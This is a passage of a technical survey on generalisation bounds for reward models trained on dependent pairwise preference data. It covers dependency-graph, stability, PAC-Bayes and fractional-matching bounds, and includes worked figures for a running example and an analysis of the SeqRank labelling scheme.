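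As with independent data, the contraction lemma replaces the losses by the score differences θᵀxᵢ. A set of nⱼ comparisons then contributes at most BΓ√nⱼ. In the running example this gives 20 × BΓ√250 / 5,000, which is BΓ/√250, and in general the complexity is at most BΓ√(χ_f/n). The whole bound becomes

R(θ) − R̂(θ) ≤ √(χ_f/n) · (2BΓ + M√(ln(1/δ)/2)),

or 3.61√(χ_f/n) for BΓ = 1 and δ = 0.05. The analyst must still fix B and φ in advance. The schedule must also not depend on the trajectories' content, a condition that London and colleagues impose as well, because otherwise the choice of pairs could bias the sample.

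Zhang and Amini state the theorem for identically distributed comparisons. If the target is a fixed panel whose members have different tastes, comparisons from different rounds do not all have the same distribution. The proof still holds because the swap only replaces a comparison with a fresh copy from the same rater, and the average over the panel equals the target risk when every member contributes the same share of comparisons.

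London and colleagues publish a bound that appears tighter. They keep the ordinary Rademacher complexity and let the dependence affect only the other term, which would reduce the gap for shared trajectories to about 0.13. Their proof swaps single comparisons between the real and the imaginary dataset even when those comparisons share an item. This step requires the swap to leave the joint distribution of the two datasets unchanged, but their justification establishes only that the datasets still have the same distribution as each other afterwards. Zhang and Amini remark that the swap needs independence within each sum. When one trajectory appears in every comparison, for example, the ordinary complexity goes to zero as comparisons accumulate, but the typical deviation does not shrink. Because the 0.13 figure has no valid proof, the calculations below use the fractional complexity.

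### The running example

Suppose first that the laboratory wants to predict the judgements of the same 20 raters on new trajectories, and that the raters' tastes do not change. Then only shared trajectories create edges. The 20 comparisons that involve trajectory A form a clique, so χ_f is at least 20. The 20 rounds are independent sets that together cover all the comparisons, so χ_f is at most 20. χ_f is therefore exactly 20, and no search for a cover is necessary.

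If the raters are a random sample too, all 250 comparisons by one rater form a clique. Each comparison has 287 neighbours, 249 through its rater and another 38 through its trajectories, so χ_f lies between 250 and 288. Its exact value depends on the schedule.

| Edges join comparisons that share | χ_f | n/χ_f | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5,000 | 0.051 |
| A trajectory | 20 | 250 | 0.228 |
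| A trajectory or a rater | 250 to 288 | 17.4 to 20 | 0.81 to 0.87 |

With raters included, the bound is vacuous however well the model fits, because n/χ_f is well below the roughly 90 needed for any guarantee. Computing χ_f more precisely would not change this.

A gap of 0.228 gives a non-vacuous bound only if the training loss is below 0.465. With Bradley–Terry labels the risk cannot fall below 0.582, so a training loss that low is practically unattainable. To get the gap below 0.111, the width of the useful range, the laboratory would need n/χ_f above roughly 1,060. That means more than 2,100 trajectories, or more than 1,000 raters if the claim is to extend beyond the panel.

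A single round of 250 comparisons would also give 0.228, so the other 4,750 labels do not improve the bound. Another 20 rounds on the same trajectories would double both n and χ_f, leaving their ratio at 250. Zhang and Amini work out a more extreme case, in which every good item is compared with every bad item. Then χ_f is the size of the larger group, so 250 good and 250 bad responses yield 62,500 comparisons that count as 250 in the bound. The extra labels do make the fitted weights more accurate in practice, but the bound does not reflect this.

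Organising the pairs into rounds helps. If the laboratory had drawn its 5,000 pairs at random, the most frequently used trajectory would typically have appeared about 34 times. By Vizing's theorem, the chromatic number would then be 34 or 35, and the gap would be about 0.30. Applying the maximum-degree limit to the original schedule gives 0.32, because that limit allows for 39 sets when 20 are enough.

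The same procedure applies to ranked lists, but the result depends on what the analyst treats as random. Under the Plackett–Luce model with fixed responses, nine independent sets of four cover the 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine, so the list again counts as four independent comparisons. If the prompts are a random sample, all 36 comparisons share a prompt and form a clique, so the list counts as one.

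Lists of unequal length make this worse, because the longest list sets χ_f for the whole dataset. For example, 1,000 prompts, half with four ranked responses and half with nine, yield 21,000 comparisons. Dividing by χ_f = 36 gives an effective sample size of 583 in the bound. Averaging the loss within each prompt and treating prompts as the examples would give 1,000.

### Bounds from stability

The Rademacher bound covers every weight list up to length B and so makes no use of how the fitting procedure picks one. Stability bounds depend on the procedure. A procedure is uniformly stable with constant β_n if deleting any one of n training comparisons changes the fitted model's loss on any possible comparison by at most β_n. For data with dependency graph G and losses between 0 and M, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability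 Bounds*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂) ≤ 2β′(Δ + 1) + ((4nβ_n + M)/n) √(Λ(G) ln(1/δ)/2),

where β′ is the largest of β_n, β_{n−1}, …, β_{n−Δ}.

The left-hand term bounds the average gap, over repeated datasets, between the loss on training comparisons and the loss on new ones. The model has lower loss on average on a training comparison because that comparison and its neighbours influenced the fit. The proof deletes all of them, at most Δ + 1 comparisons. A model fitted without them is independent of the training comparison, so its expected loss there is the same as on a new one. Stability limits how much the deletions can change the loss.

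The other term limits how far the gap strays from its average and contains the forest complexity Λ(G). Computing Λ(G) involves grouping the vertices of G into bags so that the bags form a forest, a graph without cycles, when joined wherever an edge of G runs between them. Each edge of the forest adds the square of the total number of comparisons in its two bags, and each tree adds the square of the size of its smallest bag. Λ(G) is the smallest total over all such groupings.

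Independent data give Λ = n. If each new trajectory is compared only with the one before it, the comparisons form a chain, which is a tree, and Λ is at most 4n − 3. Λ grows quickly once cycles interlock. For a square grid it is of order n^{3/2}, and *Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency* (2025) points out that this slows the bound's rate from n^{−1/2} to n^{−1/4}. The fractional Rademacher bound keeps the n^{−1/2} rate on the same graph, because two independent sets, arranged like the black and white squares of a chessboard, cover the grid and so χ_f = 2.

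Logistic regression meets the stability condition if it minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ‖θ‖² with λ fixed. Deleting one comparison changes the slope of this objective by at most 2Γ/n, and the penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least 2λ in every direction. The weights therefore move by at most Γ/(λn), so β_n is at most Γ²/(λn). The penalty also keeps the length of the weight vector below Γ/(2λ), which gives the limit M on the loss.

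This does not cover two common set-ups. Many software packages add a fixed penalty to the total loss instead of the average. In the notation above, their λ shrinks like 1/n, so the limit on β_n does not shrink. Capping the length of θ at B, as the Rademacher bound does, is also not enough, because if only one comparison involves a feature, deleting that comparison can remove the feature's weight entirely, however large n is.

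For the running example, we set Γ = 1 and λ = 1/2, which is heavy regularisation and keeps the norm of the weight vector at most 1 and M at 1.313. With independent data, the stability bound is 0.162, about three times the Rademacher figure. With shared trajectories, the limit on the average gap is only 0.031, but the fluctuation term makes the full bound uninformative. When the schedule mixes the trajectories thoroughly, no merging does much better than putting all 5,000 comparisons in one bag. That gives Λ = n² and a bound of about 11.4, although the gap can never exceed 1.313. The theorem is useful for chains and other nearly tree-like patterns, which are unusual in preference data.

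### Faster rates and PAC-Bayes versions

All the bounds above shrink like one over the square root of the effective sample size for the guarantee. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Sharper Concentration Inequalities for Multi-Graph Dependent Variables*, obtain a faster rate for the excess risk, which is the fitted model's risk minus the lowest in its class. They replace the McDiarmid step with a Bennett-type inequality, which takes variance into account, and measure complexity only among models close to the best one. For several tasks, each with its own dependency graph, *Towards Understanding Generalization of Macro-AUC in Multi-label Learning* (2023) had a rate of 1/√n. Shao and Wu improve this to log n/n if the inputs vary appreciably in only a few directions, and to 1/n for a linear model with a fixed number of features, but their worst-case rate is still 1/√n.

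The method needs the variance of the excess loss to be at most a constant times its mean. Logistic loss meets this condition when score differences are bounded, because the loss is then curved everywhere. With score differences between −1 and 1, the constant is about 10. At that value, the faster rate in Shao and Wu's theorem helps little at realistic sample sizes. One term in the bound, which does not depend on the number of features, is about 1,340χ_f/n at 95 per cent confidence. For shared trajectories this term is 5.4, and it does not fall below 0.111 until n/χ_f passes 12,000. Shao and Wu acknowledge that coarse steps in their derivation loosen the bounds.

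*Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) instead divides the possible inputs into cells within which the loss hardly varies, then bounds how far the share of training examples in each cell can deviate from its expected value. This bound uses the chromatic number of the dependency graph to account for dependence. The method applies to logistic loss, which varies little within a small cell, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. The Rademacher bound does not depend on the number of features.

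PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over weight vectors instead of one fitted vector. They grow with the distance between this distribution and a prior distribution that the analyst chose before seeing the data. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* extends them to dependent examples using χ_f. A laboratory with an older preference dataset could centre its prior on the weights fitted to that dataset, so that the distance adds little to the bound if the new fit is similar. Because the logistic loss is convex in θ, the risk of the average weight vector is no higher than the average risk, so the guarantee also covers the single model with those average weights. Standard PAC-Bayes bounds for bounded losses require a limit on the weights. The effective sample size is still n/χ_f, which is at most 20 when the raters are treated as random.

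Tang and Liu (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification*, drop the requirement that all examples have the same distribution. Their networks classify the nodes of a growing graph, such as the users of a social network, and they define risk as the expected loss on the next node given all the data so far. For preferences, the corresponding risk would be the expected loss on the next comparison given the 5,000 already collected. That suits a laboratory that plans to continue with the same trajectories and raters, but it is not the risk on unrelated trajectories or new raters.

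### Weak dependence costs as much as strong

The main weakness of the method is that an edge records only whether two comparisons may be dependent, not how strongly. If labels by the same rater had an intraclass correlation of 0.0001, the 5,000 comparisons would estimate the average loss of a fixed model about as well as 4,880 independent ones, but the method would still count them as 20 or fewer. If the correlation came from differences in the raters' tastes and those differences vanished, the rater edges would disappear and the figure would jump to 250. The method ignores the strength of dependence because the bound has to hold for every dataset with the given graph, including one in which a rater's 250 comparisons are copies of each other.

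The loss is less severe for trajectories, because the effective sample size for the variance can also fall as low as 250 when shared trajectories are the only link between comparisons. The graph therefore gives the right order of magnitude in the worst case. The bound is looser than necessary when comparisons that share a trajectory have only weakly correlated losses. At a correlation of 0.03, the effective sample size for the variance would be about 2,300.

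Weighted dependency graphs, which Valentin Féray introduced in 2018, are a natural remedy because each edge has a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects the strength of the dependence. *Computational barriers for permutation-based problems, and cumulants of weakly dependent random variables* (2025) uses them to bound cumulants, quantities that describe the shape of a distribution, the first two of which are the mean and variance. A generalisation bound would also require controlling the largest gap across all weight lists, which the paper does not attempt. Zhang and Amini list learning bounds from weighted graphs as future work.

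Barman and Viswanathan also work with weighted graphs, but their weights sit on the vertices and represent each variable's range, so weak edges still count in full. They derive a tail bound by dividing a graph into independent sets of nearly equal total weight. They describe it as slightly weaker than Janson's and not new. In the running example, for a single fixed θ and shared trajectories, it gives a gap of 0.30, compared with 0.14 from Janson's inequality with the same maximum degree.

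*Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) gives bounds for dependence that fades with distance along the graph, as it does in time series. This does not help with dependence from shared raters, since all of a rater's comparisons are at distance one from each other. Dependence from shared trajectories leaves more room for improvement, because the graph does not record that the comparisons are built from 500 independent trajectories. A method can use the trajectories directly, for instance by weighting comparisons so that no trajectory has too much of the total weight.

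## Tighter bounds for comparisons that share trajectories

Wang and colleagues choose such weights by solving an optimisation problem. They represent a dataset as a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join more than two vertices. The vertices are objects, and each example is an edge that joins the objects it consists of. In preference data, each comparison joins two trajectories, and also the rater if the analyst treats raters as a random sample. The hypergraph shows which object two comparisons share, whereas a dependency graph shows only that they overlap.

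### Choosing the weights

Comparison i gets a weight wᵢ ≥ 0. For every object, the weights of the comparisons that involve it must add up to at most 1. Weights that obey these limits form a fractional matching, and the analyst wants the one with the largest total:

maximise Σᵢ wᵢ, subject to wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ ≤ 1 over the comparisons that involve each object.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In the running example it has 5,000 weights and at most 520 limits. The largest total, ν*, is the effective sample size for the guarantee.

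The weighted training loss is R̂_w(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) / |w|, where |w| is the total weight. Wang and colleagues prove a version of Hoeffding's inequality for it. For one θ fixed in advance and losses between 0 and M, it gives

P(R(θ) − R̂_w(θ) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2|w|t²/M²).

Janson's proof divides the comparisons into independent sets. This one averages over the objects one at a time. Hold everything fixed except trajectory A. The quantity exp(s Σ wᵢℓᵢ) is a product of the factors exp(sℓᵢ), each raised to the power wᵢ, and only the comparisons that involve A can vary. Their exponents add up to at most 1, which makes the product a concave function of the factors. Its average is therefore at most the same product with each factor replaced by its own average. Repeating this for every object gives

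E[exp(s Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ)] ≤ Πᵢ (E[exp(sℓᵢ)])^{wᵢ},

and the tail bound follows as it does for independent data. The chance error in a single judgement counts as one more object, which belongs to that comparison alone and so adds no new limit.

Wang and colleagues also give an inequality that uses the variance of the loss. Suppose |w| = 250 and the loss has a variance of 0.06, about what Bradley–Terry labels produce when score differences are around 0.5. The gap for a single fixed model is then at most 0.044 with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 0.102 from the inequality that uses only the range of the loss.

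Besides the independence assumptions described earlier, both inequalities require that the choice of pairs does not depend on the features. *Learning from networked examples in a k-partite graph* (Wang, Ramon and Guo, 2017) illustrates this with film ratings. Cinema visitors break the condition because they choose films they expect to like, but a jury that watches randomly assigned films satisfies it. The laboratory's schedule, like the jury's assignments, does not depend on the features.

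### Where the weights help

To show what a dependency graph leaves out, Wang and colleagues consider n examples in which every pair shares an object but no object belongs to more than two examples. The graph joins every example to every other, so n/χ_f = 1. If all n examples shared a single object, the graph would be the same, and an effective sample size of 1 would be reasonable because that object could determine every outcome. But when each object belongs to only two examples, every example can have a weight of 1/2, which gives an effective sample size of n/2.

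This can happen on a small scale in preference data. Suppose one rater compares A with B and C with D, and another compares A with C and B with D. Any two of the four comparisons share a trajectory or a rater, so graph colouring counts them as one. Each trajectory and each rater appears in exactly two comparisons, so each comparison can have weight 1/2, for a total weight of 2.

The advantage cannot grow much larger, because a comparison contains at most three objects. If every two of n examples share a different object, each example must contain n − 1 objects, so at most four comparisons can overlap in this way. More generally, ν* is at most three times the size of the largest set of independent comparisons, because every other comparison shares an object with that set, and the set has at most three objects per comparison.

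Weights help more when some trajectories appear far more often than others. Suppose 100 comparisons share no trajectories, and ten more all involve trajectory A. Then χ_f = 10, and the effective sample size in the unweighted bound is 110/10 = 11. Adding an eleventh comparison with A reduces it to 111/11, or about 10.1, so collecting more data makes the bound worse. With weights of 1 on the 100 comparisons and 1/10 on the other ten, the effective sample size is 101, and it stays at 101 when the eleventh is added.

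The unweighted average itself can also become less accurate. If the losses of comparisons that share A have a correlation of one half, the highest possible, adding the eleventh comparison lowers the effective sample size for the variance from 78 to 74.

Wang and colleagues also improve the bound for equal weights. If no object appears in more than ω comparisons, every comparison can have weight 1/ω, so n/ω replaces n/χ_f. The new bound is never worse, since ω ≤ χ_f. It is hardly better when comparisons share only trajectories and no pair repeats, because χ_f is then between ω and ω + 1 by Vizing's theorem.

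| Comparisons | n/χ_f | n/ω | ν* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of five: A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–A | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two raters, four pairwise dependent comparisons | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 separate comparisons and ten that share A | 11 | 11 | 101 |
| 5,000 random pairs of 500 trajectories | 143 to 147 | 147 | 250 |
| Running example, trajectories only | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Running example, trajectories and raters | 17.4 to 20 | 20 | 20 |

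The figures for the running example do not require a solver. If only trajectories count, adding up the 500 limits includes every weight twice, so the total weight is at most 250. Equal weights of 1/20 reach that maximum. Including the raters adds 20 limits that together include every weight once, so the total is at most 20, and equal weights of 1/250 reach it. Unequal weights would not raise either total, because the laboratory already uses every trajectory and every rater equally often.

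Several sets of weights can reach the same maximum total. In the running example, a weight of 1 on one round and 0 on the other 19 also gives 250. This choice gives the same guarantee but discards 4,750 labels that would help average out the raters' errors. A solver may return it, but the analyst can avoid this by fixing the total at its maximum and then minimising Σ wᵢ², which spreads the weight as evenly as the limits allow.

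### From one weight list to a fitted model

To cover a fitted model, Wang and colleagues use the covering number N(H, r), the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the set of models H. Their learning theorem is for squared loss. It assumes that H is compact and convex and that no prediction differs from the label by more than K. If the fitted model minimises the weighted training loss, then

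P(excess risk ≥ ε) ≤ N(H, ε/(12K)) exp(−ν*ε²/(300K⁴)).

Their proof ends with a stronger exponent, −ν*ε/(300K²). A footnote mentions that similar results are possible for other losses, but the paper does not derive one for logistic loss. The constants are also too large for the bound to be useful in the running example. Even with this exponent and a covering number of 1, 95 per cent confidence with ν* = 250 requires ε = 3.6K², but the excess risk can never exceed K². Reducing ε to K²/10 would require an effective sample size of about 9,000.

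For logistic loss, an analyst can get a tighter bound by extending the argument about the 20 rounds, which works for any collection of sets of disjoint pairs, even if the sets overlap. Among 5,000 random pairs drawn from 500 trajectories, there are almost certainly many sets of 250 disjoint pairs. The analyst finds a number of these sets from the schedule alone, then weights each comparison by the fraction of those sets that contain it. The weighted training loss is then the average of the losses on the sets, so the gap is at most 0.228 for every θ, whatever the number of features. Without weights, the bound for the same data was about 0.30.

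### Comparing every pair

Suppose the laboratory had collected a label for every pair of its N trajectories. An average over all pairs of independent objects is a U-statistic, a type of estimate that Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* (Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, 2008) uses U-statistics to analyse learning to rank.

Put the trajectories in some order and pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. This gives ⌊N/2⌋ disjoint pairs. Across all possible orders every pair appears equally often, so

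average loss over all pairs = average, over all orders, of the average loss over ⌊N/2⌋ disjoint pairs.

This is the same argument about rounds, applied to every possible round. For logistic loss it gives a gap of 3.61/√⌊N/2⌋, or 0.228 for 500 trajectories. The laboratory would get the same figure from all 124,750 pairs as from its 5,000. *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Sample Average Approximation* (2026) uses the same argument for a problem in which the pairs are differences between regression residuals.

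Clémençon and colleagues bound the probability of ranking a pair wrongly. They point out that the same bound would hold for someone who paired each item once and discarded the remaining pairs, so it does not reflect any benefit from the additional comparisons. In their setting, each item has its own noisy quality score and a comparison shows which score is higher, without any raters, so repeating a comparison always gives the same answer. The argument still works when raters make a separate error in each judgement, because disjoint pairs remain independent.

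Another decomposition, also due to Hoeffding, shows how much the additional comparisons contribute. For a fixed θ, let h(a) be the expected loss when trajectory a meets a random opponent, minus the risk. Then

R̂(θ) − R(θ) = (2/N) Σⱼ h(aⱼ) + W,

where the sum runs over the N trajectories. W contains the effects of particular pairings and the raters' errors, and it becomes negligible as N grows. The sum remains, and it is an average of only N independent terms. If the laboratory happened to generate unusually easy trajectories, no number of comparisons among them would correct this.

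Let τ again be the correlation between the losses of two comparisons that share a trajectory. Even without W, the effective sample size for the variance cannot exceed N/(4τ), which is about 4,170 for τ = 0.03 and 500 trajectories. The laboratory's 5,000 comparisons give an effective sample size of 2,340. Labelling all 124,750 possible comparisons, about 25 times as many, would raise it only to 4,040.

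A sample of the pairs is therefore nearly as good as all of them. Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2015), in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove that the 1/√N rate still holds when the number of randomly chosen pairs is only proportional to N. They wanted to reduce computing time, but a laboratory could use the same approach to reduce the number of labels it needs. They also find that sampling from all possible pairs works much better than using every pair within a small group of items. In the running example, comparing every pair among 100 trajectories would take 4,950 labels, almost the whole budget. The bound would be 0.51 instead of 0.228, and at τ = 0.03 the effective sample size for the variance would be 720 instead of 2,340.

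#### The condition for faster rates

Clémençon and colleagues also prove that the excess risk can fall faster than 1/√N. Now let h(a) be trajectory a's average excess loss against a random opponent, minus the overall excess risk Λ. The condition is that, for some constants c > 0 and α between 0 and 1, every model satisfies

Var(h) ≤ c Λ^α.

Models close to the best one must therefore have an excess loss that varies little between trajectories. With α = 0, the condition always holds and brings no improvement. As α approaches 1, the rate approaches 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. The condition restricts only the variance that remains after averaging over opponents, so it is easier to meet than a similar condition on single pairs.

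Logistic loss with bounded score differences satisfies this condition with α = 1, because it meets the stricter single-pair condition of Shao and Wu. But the theorem applies to models that minimise the number of wrongly ranked pairs, so logistic regression would need a new proof. Even a faster rate might not give a useful bound, because the constants in Shao and Wu's faster bound were large.

### Good responses against bad ones

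When a dataset compares each of m₊ good responses with each of m₋ bad ones, Zhang and Amini state that with probability at least 1 − δ

R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + 4BΓ/√m + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), where m = min(m₊, m₋).

The rate depends on the size of the smaller class because each response can appear in only one disjoint pair, so there can be no more pairs than responses in that class. With 450 good responses and 50 bad ones, a developer has 22,500 comparisons, but the bound's effective sample size is 50. More good responses would add comparisons without improving the bound.

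The corollary cannot be right for the loss Zhang and Amini use, which is 1 if the model ranks a pair wrongly and 0 otherwise. This loss depends only on the sign of the score difference, so dividing all the weights by a thousand leaves every loss unchanged but shrinks the term 4BΓ/√m by a factor of a thousand. The bound would then hardly depend on the set of models, even though a model with enough features can fit random labels perfectly. The error comes from applying the contraction lemma to a discontinuous loss.

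Logistic loss changes gradually, so the lemma applies. With BΓ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 3.61/√m. This bound is 0.51 for the 450 good and 50 bad responses.

### Recovering the direction of the weights

Instead of bounding the risk, Kadıoğlu and colleagues study how much data it takes to recover the true weights θ⋆. They assume that the features of each trajectory follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix C, and that the laboratory draws pairs at random. Their estimator is

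θ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ Ĉ⁻¹xᵢ,

where Ĉ is an estimate of C from a separate set of N trajectories. Multiplying xᵢ by yᵢ makes every feature difference point from the losing trajectory to the winning one. The average of these differences shows which features winners tend to have, and Ĉ⁻¹ corrects for features that vary more than others or vary together.

Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables, implies that the expected value of θ̂ is c₁θ⋆, where c₁ = 4E[f′(θ⋆ᵀx)] and f is the curve that turns score differences into probabilities. θ̂ therefore estimates the direction of the weights but not their length. The direction is enough to predict which trajectory a rater will probably prefer, but not the probability of that preference. For the logistic curve, c₁ is at most 1, and it is above about 0.79 if nearly all score differences lie between −1 and 1.

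A logistic fit instead chooses the weights that minimise the training loss. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, it recovers the length of the weight vector as well as its direction, and it does not need Gaussian features. The theorem of Kadıoğlu and colleagues does not cover logistic fits.

For d features, the theorem guarantees an error of at most ε, with high probability, from on the order of d/ε² trajectories (up to logarithms) and dN log³N/ε² comparisons. Both numbers grow if some combination of features hardly varies. Two earlier analyses, one by Niranjan and Rajkumar and the other by Chiang and colleagues, treated pairs with a common item as independent. Niranjan and Rajkumar concluded that the number of comparisons need only grow like a power of log N.

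Kadıoğlu and colleagues doubt that their bound on the number of comparisons is tight. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but if they were 1, the bound for 10 features, 500 trajectories and ε = 1 would be 1.2 million comparisons, almost ten times the number of distinct pairs. In their simulations with 2,500 trajectories, the error hardly fell once the number of comparisons passed N log N, or about 19,600. For 500 trajectories, N log N is about 3,100, so if the same pattern holds, adding to the laboratory's 5,000 comparisons would hardly reduce the error.

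The excess comes largely from how the proof handles label noise. The proof bounds the error in each trajectory's average label separately and adds the bounds, as though all the errors pointed in the same direction. In practice, most of them would cancel. Kadıoğlu and colleagues do not determine how many comparisons are necessary, and the question still appears to be open.

### Separating trajectories from labels

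The proof of Kadıoğlu and colleagues separates the error due to the sample of trajectories from the error due to noisy labels. The same idea tightens the logistic bound. Let R̃(θ) be the expected loss if the same raters judged the same 5,000 pairs afresh. Then

R(θ) − R̂(θ) = [R(θ) − R̃(θ)] + [R̃(θ) − R̂(θ)].

The left bracket depends on the trajectories and the right bracket on randomness in the labels. Suppose the labels are independent given what each rater saw, and no preference is more one-sided than 73 to 27. The second condition holds if the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model from the class with BΓ = 1.

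Averaging over possible labels makes the loss less sensitive to θ. Its slope becomes the difference between the model's probability and the true one. Both lie between 0.269 and 0.731, so the slope is at most 0.462, whereas the earlier proof had to allow for a slope of 1. The range of the expected loss is also at most 0.462. Applying the argument about rounds to R̃ bounds the left bracket, with probability at least 97.5 per cent, by

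0.462 × (2/√250 + √(ln 40/500)) = 0.098.

The right bracket equals (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢθᵀxᵢ, where eᵢ is the part of the rater's answer that the inputs cannot predict. Its largest value over all θ is B/n times the length of Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ. Because the labels are independent given the inputs, the average of this maximum is at most BΓ/(2√n), or 0.007. McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.019 at the same 97.5 per cent confidence level.

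With probability at least 95 per cent, the whole gap is therefore at most 0.124, a little over half of the earlier bound of 0.228. More labels on the same trajectories now tighten the bound, but they can reduce only the 0.026 that comes from the labels.

The bound is 0.124, still wider than the useful range of 0.111. It would fall below 0.111 with 5,000 comparisons spread over about 680 trajectories, whereas the earlier bound needed more than 2,100 trajectories. The bound applies only to new trajectories judged by the same panel.

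## A reward-learning bound under dependence: the SeqRank study

The calculations so far relied on a schedule the laboratory drew up before seeing any trajectories. They do not cover SeqRank, which uses inferred labels and can base its questions on earlier answers. Hwang and colleagues proved a separate generalisation bound for such data and tested the method on simulated and real robots.

### Choosing pairs and inferring labels

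In each round of data collection, a rater makes N comparisons among M = N + 1 trajectories drawn at random from the replay buffer. (This M is unrelated to the limit on the loss.) Ordinary pairs would need 2N trajectories for the same number of comparisons. The rater compares each new trajectory, the challenger, with one they have already seen, the defender. In the sequential scheme the defender is the latest trajectory, and in the root scheme it is the best one so far.

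Both schemes then add every label that follows by transitivity. Hwang and colleagues give an example with ten trajectories whose rewards, in order of appearance, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. The rater gives nine answers in each scheme. The sequential scheme can infer labels only where the rewards keep rising or keep falling, as in 8, 6, 4, 3, where three answers yield six pairs. It gets 15 pairs in total. The root scheme gets 26, because when the trajectory with reward 9 beats the previous best, it also beats the seven ranked below that best.

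The order in this example happens to favour the root scheme. In a random order, trajectory t is the best so far with probability 1/t, and it then yields t − 1 pairs. Otherwise it loses and yields one pair. Its expected contribution is therefore 2(1 − 1/t) pairs. Ten trajectories yield 14.1 pairs on average, and the average number of pairs per answer approaches two as rounds get longer.

For the sequential scheme, Hwang and colleagues derive a limit of 1/(e − 2), or 1.392 pairs per answer. The correct limit appears to be slightly higher. The rewards of k consecutive trajectories steadily rise or steadily fall with probability 2/k!, and summing over k ≥ 2 gives 2(e − 2), or 1.437. With four trajectories, the average over all 24 orders is 3.75 pairs, while the paper's recurrence gives 3.72. The recurrence treats the trajectories after each turning point as freshly shuffled, but a trajectory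 at a peak tends to have a high reward, which makes a long fall more likely. The difference hardly affects the bound.

### The theorem and its rates

Theorem 3 of the paper adapts the dependency-graph bound, with Δ + 1 in place of χ_f. Let S be the number of pairs after T rounds, including the inferred ones, and let Δ be the largest degree in any round's graph. With probability at least 1 − δ, every θ satisfies

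R(θ) − R̂(θ) ≤ √((Δ + 1)/S) · (2FB + 3L√(ln(4/δ)/2)),

where B limits the length of the weights, and F and L are constants that grow with the round length at the rate M². Two lemmas limit the degree, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

sequential: Δ ≤ 2 + ln(1 + M/ln(1/(1 − δ))),

root: Δ ≤ M(2 − δ) − 3.

The sequential limit is only logarithmic because long rising or falling stretches are rare. In the root scheme, the best trajectory appears in M − 1 pairs and the previous best may appear in almost as many. The root limit is therefore close to the worst case, in which a pair shares a trajectory with 2(M − 2) others from the same round. For M = 51 and δ = 0.05, the root limit is 96 and the worst case is 98.

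With M fixed and δ = 1/T, Hwang and colleagues obtain rates of √(ln T/T) for both ordinary pairs and the root scheme, and √((ln T)²/T) for the sequential scheme. They conclude that the root scheme supplies extra labels without slowing the rate, while the sequential scheme slows it by a logarithmic factor.

That factor comes from how the sequential limit grows as δ shrinks. With M fixed, Δ cannot exceed 2(M − 2) for any number of rounds, so all three methods have the same rate. The rates leave out constants, which differ greatly. With 100 rounds of 50 answers and δ = 0.01 in the degree limits, the effective sample size for the guarantee, S/(Δ + 1), is 5,000 for ordinary pairs, about 600 for the sequential scheme and 94 for the root scheme.

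Even the 600 is too generous if the graph joins all pairs that share a trajectory. The sequential limit on Δ is 10.5 here. In about four out of five such datasets, some stretch of seven or more trajectories keeps rising or falling, and the pair of trajectories at its two ends shares a trajectory with at least 11 other pairs. Δ therefore exceeds the limit far more often than the 1 per cent that the lemma allows.

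### The bound at realistic sizes

The factor M² makes the theorem uninformative at any realistic round length. If F and L equalled M² exactly and B were 1, the root scheme's bound for the 100 rounds would be about 1,700 at 95 per cent confidence, whereas the gap can never exceed 1.313 in the class with BΓ = 1. Splitting the same 5,000 answers into rounds of ten would lower the bound only to 38. The paper gives only the growth rate of F and L, so their constant factors could be smaller than 1, but they would have to be about 1/17,000 to bring 1,700 down to 0.1.

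An analyst can avoid M² by averaging the loss within each round and treating the round as one example, as Barreto and colleagues do with raters. If the T rounds are independent and have the same distribution, the bound on the gap is 3.61/√T, or 0.361 for 100 rounds. In the sequential scheme, the analyst can get a tighter bound by discarding the inferred labels. The answered pairs form a chain, so alternate pairs are independent of each other and χ_f = 2. This does not work in the root scheme, because the defender depends on all earlier trajectories in the round, including those outside the pair.

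| 5,000 answers in 100 rounds, BΓ = 1, rater effects ignored | Trajectories | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 10,000 | 0.051 |
| Sequential scheme, answered pairs only | 5,100 | 0.072 |
| Either scheme with inferred pairs, rounds as examples | 5,100 | 0.361 |

Including the inferred labels makes the guarantee about five times as loose as it would be without them. The guarantee in the last row covers only pairs that the same scheme would produce in a new round.

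### Pairs that are easier than new ones

That restriction matters because inferred pairs are unusually easy to rank. The sequential scheme can infer a label for the first and third trajectories only if the second trajectory's reward lies between theirs, which is more likely when their rewards are far apart. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average difference is 1/3 for two random trajectories and 1/2 for a pair inferred across one intermediate trajectory.

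Easier training pairs break Zhang and Amini's assumption that all comparisons have the same distribution. With noiseless labels and exactly correct scores, a model has an average loss of 0.547 on random new pairs. As rounds get longer, its average training loss tends to 0.523 under the sequential scheme and 0.484 under the root scheme, where nearly every pair compares one of the best trajectories with a random one. More data does not remove these differences. The root scheme's difference of 0.063 exceeds the whole bound of 0.051 for 5,000 ordinary pairs, so the guarantee cannot apply to random new pairs.

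### Policies that learn from earlier labels

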